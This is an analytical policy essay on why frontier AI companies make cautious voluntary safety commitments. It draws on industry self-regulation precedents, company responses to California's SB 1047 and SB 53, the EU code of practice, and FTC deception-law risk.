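Researchers can measure a chemical plant's emissions in pounds, but nobody has a comparable unit for how safely a company develops AI. The most important failures may also be rare accidents, which don't show up in yearly figures until they happen. King and Lenox, who studied one of the most closely measured industries in the United States, wrote that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, and AI is probably one of them.

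They also had more than a thousand nonmembers to compare with the members. Only a few companies build frontier models, and most of the American ones signed in 2023. If xAI behaves differently from Google, that could just as easily be because Elon Musk runs it as because it never signed.

Frontier AI firms also compete more freely than utilities did in the 1990s, when regulators had to approve utilities' rates and new plants. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes frontier AI as an "existential race" for market share and says companies invest too little in safety research because it is expensive and rivals get much of the benefit. Both problems make ambitious promises harder to keep. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and argues for an insurance mandate, but his points about competition don't depend on that proposal.

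However, the small number of AI companies could be an advantage. The most encouraging precedent is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite research that found it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. INPO involved few companies, regulation reduced competition among them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed it with the power to punish. INPO has twice given the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

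Frontier developers are similar in number to nuclear operators, and their reputations may depend on one another to a similar degree. Trout thinks an AI disaster on the scale of the Three Mile Island accident would damage every developer. That shared risk gives them a reason to want rivals to behave well. But they have no regulator that can shut them down if a voluntary scheme fails, and they compete much harder than nuclear operators did.

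### The laws companies opposed and accepted

If the incentive account is right, companies should accept laws that stay close to their existing practice and resist laws that add large costs or penalties. Their general statements in favor of regulation are weak evidence on this point, because a company gives up very little by making them. *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris* (2024) quotes ten chief executives who wanted regulation or were open to it, but Arvind Krishna of IBM supported it only if it was "light touch". Harris, who had worked at Meta, told senators that technology lobbyists often arrive at the last minute and change every "shall" in a bill to "may". He had helped write two California bills, so he was not a neutral observer.

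Firms' responses to specific bills are a better test of their support for regulation. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued them for serious failures. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic first asked for changes, including less power for the state to act before harm had occurred. After lawmakers accepted some of them, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it that September.

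Three months before the legislature passed SB 1047, OpenAI, Google and Meta had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks and follow them. The safety plan in the bill was similar, and the main difference was what would happen to a company that failed to comply. This suggests that the companies objected more to the penalties than to the work, although the bill's audits would also have added some work.

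The companies gave other reasons for opposing the bill. OpenAI argued that rules on frontier AI should come from the federal government, not individual states. Meta worried that developers who release model weights could be liable for what others did with them. Both concerns are reasonable, and either would lead a company to oppose this bill while supporting other regulation. The companies' opposition is therefore consistent with the incentive account but doesn't prove it.

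Musk doesn't fit this account well. He said California should probably pass SB 1047 before xAI had published a safety framework, so the bill would have required more new work from his company than from Anthropic or OpenAI. He may have been sincere, since he had warned about AI for years. He may also have expected the law to slow his larger rivals.

SB 53, California's narrower law of 2025, mainly required developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. It left out the audits and the liability for harm that had made SB 1047 controversial. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, pointing out that it would formalize practices that leading developers already followed. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they met certain federal or European standards. After he signed the law, Meta called it a positive step. The change in tone fits the account well, although some technology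 trade groups opposed SB 53 too, and companies can object through such groups instead of in their own names.

A third test is the code of practice for general-purpose AI models that the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies could sign it to show that they were complying with the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. But it later signed the separate code on marking AI-made content.

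Companies had more to gain from signing the EU's general-purpose AI code than from making the White House promises, because the EU AI Act applied to them whether they signed or not. Signing mainly gave them a clearer way to comply and a smoother relationship with the regulator. They would have given up those benefits by refusing, which may be why so many accepted a fairly detailed text. Governments can get more out of voluntary codes when a binding law already applies, because companies then have less reason to hold out for weaker commitments.

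The White House accord of 2026 also fits this account. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn its four layers of oversight into law. They had agreed to the wording of all four and already had some in place, so such a law would burden them much less than one written by someone else.

### The legal risk of a precise promise

In the United States, a company that breaks a voluntary promise can get into legal trouble even though the promise is not enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices. Under the commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A broken public promise can meet that test, and a company avoids this risk if it never makes the promise.

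The law therefore discourages ambitious promises. If a company promises to publish its safety test results within 30 days of every release, anyone can check whether it did, and a late report could become evidence in a deception case. A promise to "prioritize" safety research would be hard to prove false. Careful lawyers will prefer the second promise even if the company intends to publish within 30 days. The companies that signed the accord later agreed that they "will aim" to have board committees meet by the end of January 2027, wording consistent with such advice.

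The penalty can be large but often comes late. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, so it typically settles for an order that restricts what the company may do. Breaking that order can lead to a fine. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of deceiving users about privacy, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order.

In the made-up example, stronger enforcement gets companies to keep the promises they sign, but it also discourages them from signing promises they don't expect to keep. Governments that want both strong enforcement and many signatories will probably have to accept promises that are easier to keep.

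Deception law also covers some AI promises better than others. Consumers might choose a chatbot because the company says it tests for dangers or protects children. They are much less likely to choose one because of how the company stores its model weights, so the FTC would have trouble showing that a false claim about storage affected their choice. Investors might care more about storage, and companies that sell shares can also face securities claims if they mislead investors about important risks.

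The risk became more immediate in 2026. On September 30, an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry that included Anthropic and OpenAI, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The inquiry had been under way for weeks, according to Axios in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026). The inquiry doesn't mean that the FTC considers any of the voluntary commitments deceptive, but a company lawyer who thought in 2023 that nobody would ever check those commitments has less reason to think so now.

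The companies also had commercial reasons to avoid precise duties, and the officials negotiating with them may have been too rushed to insist on them, so this law doesn't explain the vague wording of every promise. But the September 2023 signatories added qualifiers about legal and contractual obligations to their version, so lawyers clearly had some influence on the text.

### Three less cynical explanations

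Governments may have asked only for what companies could do. The White House wanted promises that would take effect immediately, so it could hardly have asked for safeguards that nobody had built. This explanation is compatible with the incentive account, since whether a request is achievable depends partly on whether companies are willing to sign.

The two accounts differ more in what they predict. A realistic government would ask for more as companies became able to do more, and this has happened to some extent. The Seoul text included a commitment to safety frameworks, and the accord included one to outside checks, each soon after some leading companies had started using them. Both texts added little work for the leaders but raised the standard for other companies.

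The second explanation is that promises spread good practice from leaders to laggards. A promise can be existing practice for one company and a real change for another. Seoul is the best example, because nine companies that apparently had no framework when the first group signed did have one about a year later. In the made-up example, all of the extra effort from the promise at level 5 also comes from the weakest firm.

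Leading firms also have selfish reasons to want this. The firm at level 8 loses nothing by promising level 7, while a rival at level 5 has to pay 2 to reach it. Delmas and Montes-Sancho cite scholars who think chemical companies with good safety records helped start Responsible Care partly to impose costs on their competitors. If the promise does make the weaker firms improve, the leaders' motive doesn't matter much.

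King and Lenox tested whether members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, would learn from one another, adopt new values or feel shamed into improving. Good practice is supposed to spread in these ways without penalties, but members improved no faster than outsiders, so the program apparently didn't spread it. Safety frameworks may have spread better among AI companies because anyone could see which companies had failed to publish one. It is much harder to see whether a company has copied a rival's internal tests or security.

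The third explanation is that a promise can stop companies from getting worse. For the firm already at level 8, a promise to stay there costs nothing on the day it signs. If competition later tempts the firm to save money by dropping to level 6, keeping the promise will cost it 2. With a 30% chance of detection, the firm stays at 8, and the promise has preserved two levels of effort. Anyone who compared the firm before and after signing would see no change and conclude that the promise had done nothing.

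Anthropic made a similar argument for SB 53, warning that without a legal requirement, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing pressure to cut back on safety and disclosure in order to compete. A voluntary promise gives weaker protection because the company can often rewrite it. Several leading developers loosened their promises to stop dangerous work when competition had made those promises harder to keep.

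The White House commitments are somewhat harder to rewrite, because the companies made them jointly and the government published the text. Public attention seems to have been enough to get Anthropic to restore them to its website in 2025. But restoring a list to a web page is easy, and the same attention might not stop a company from dropping a safety practice that had become expensive.
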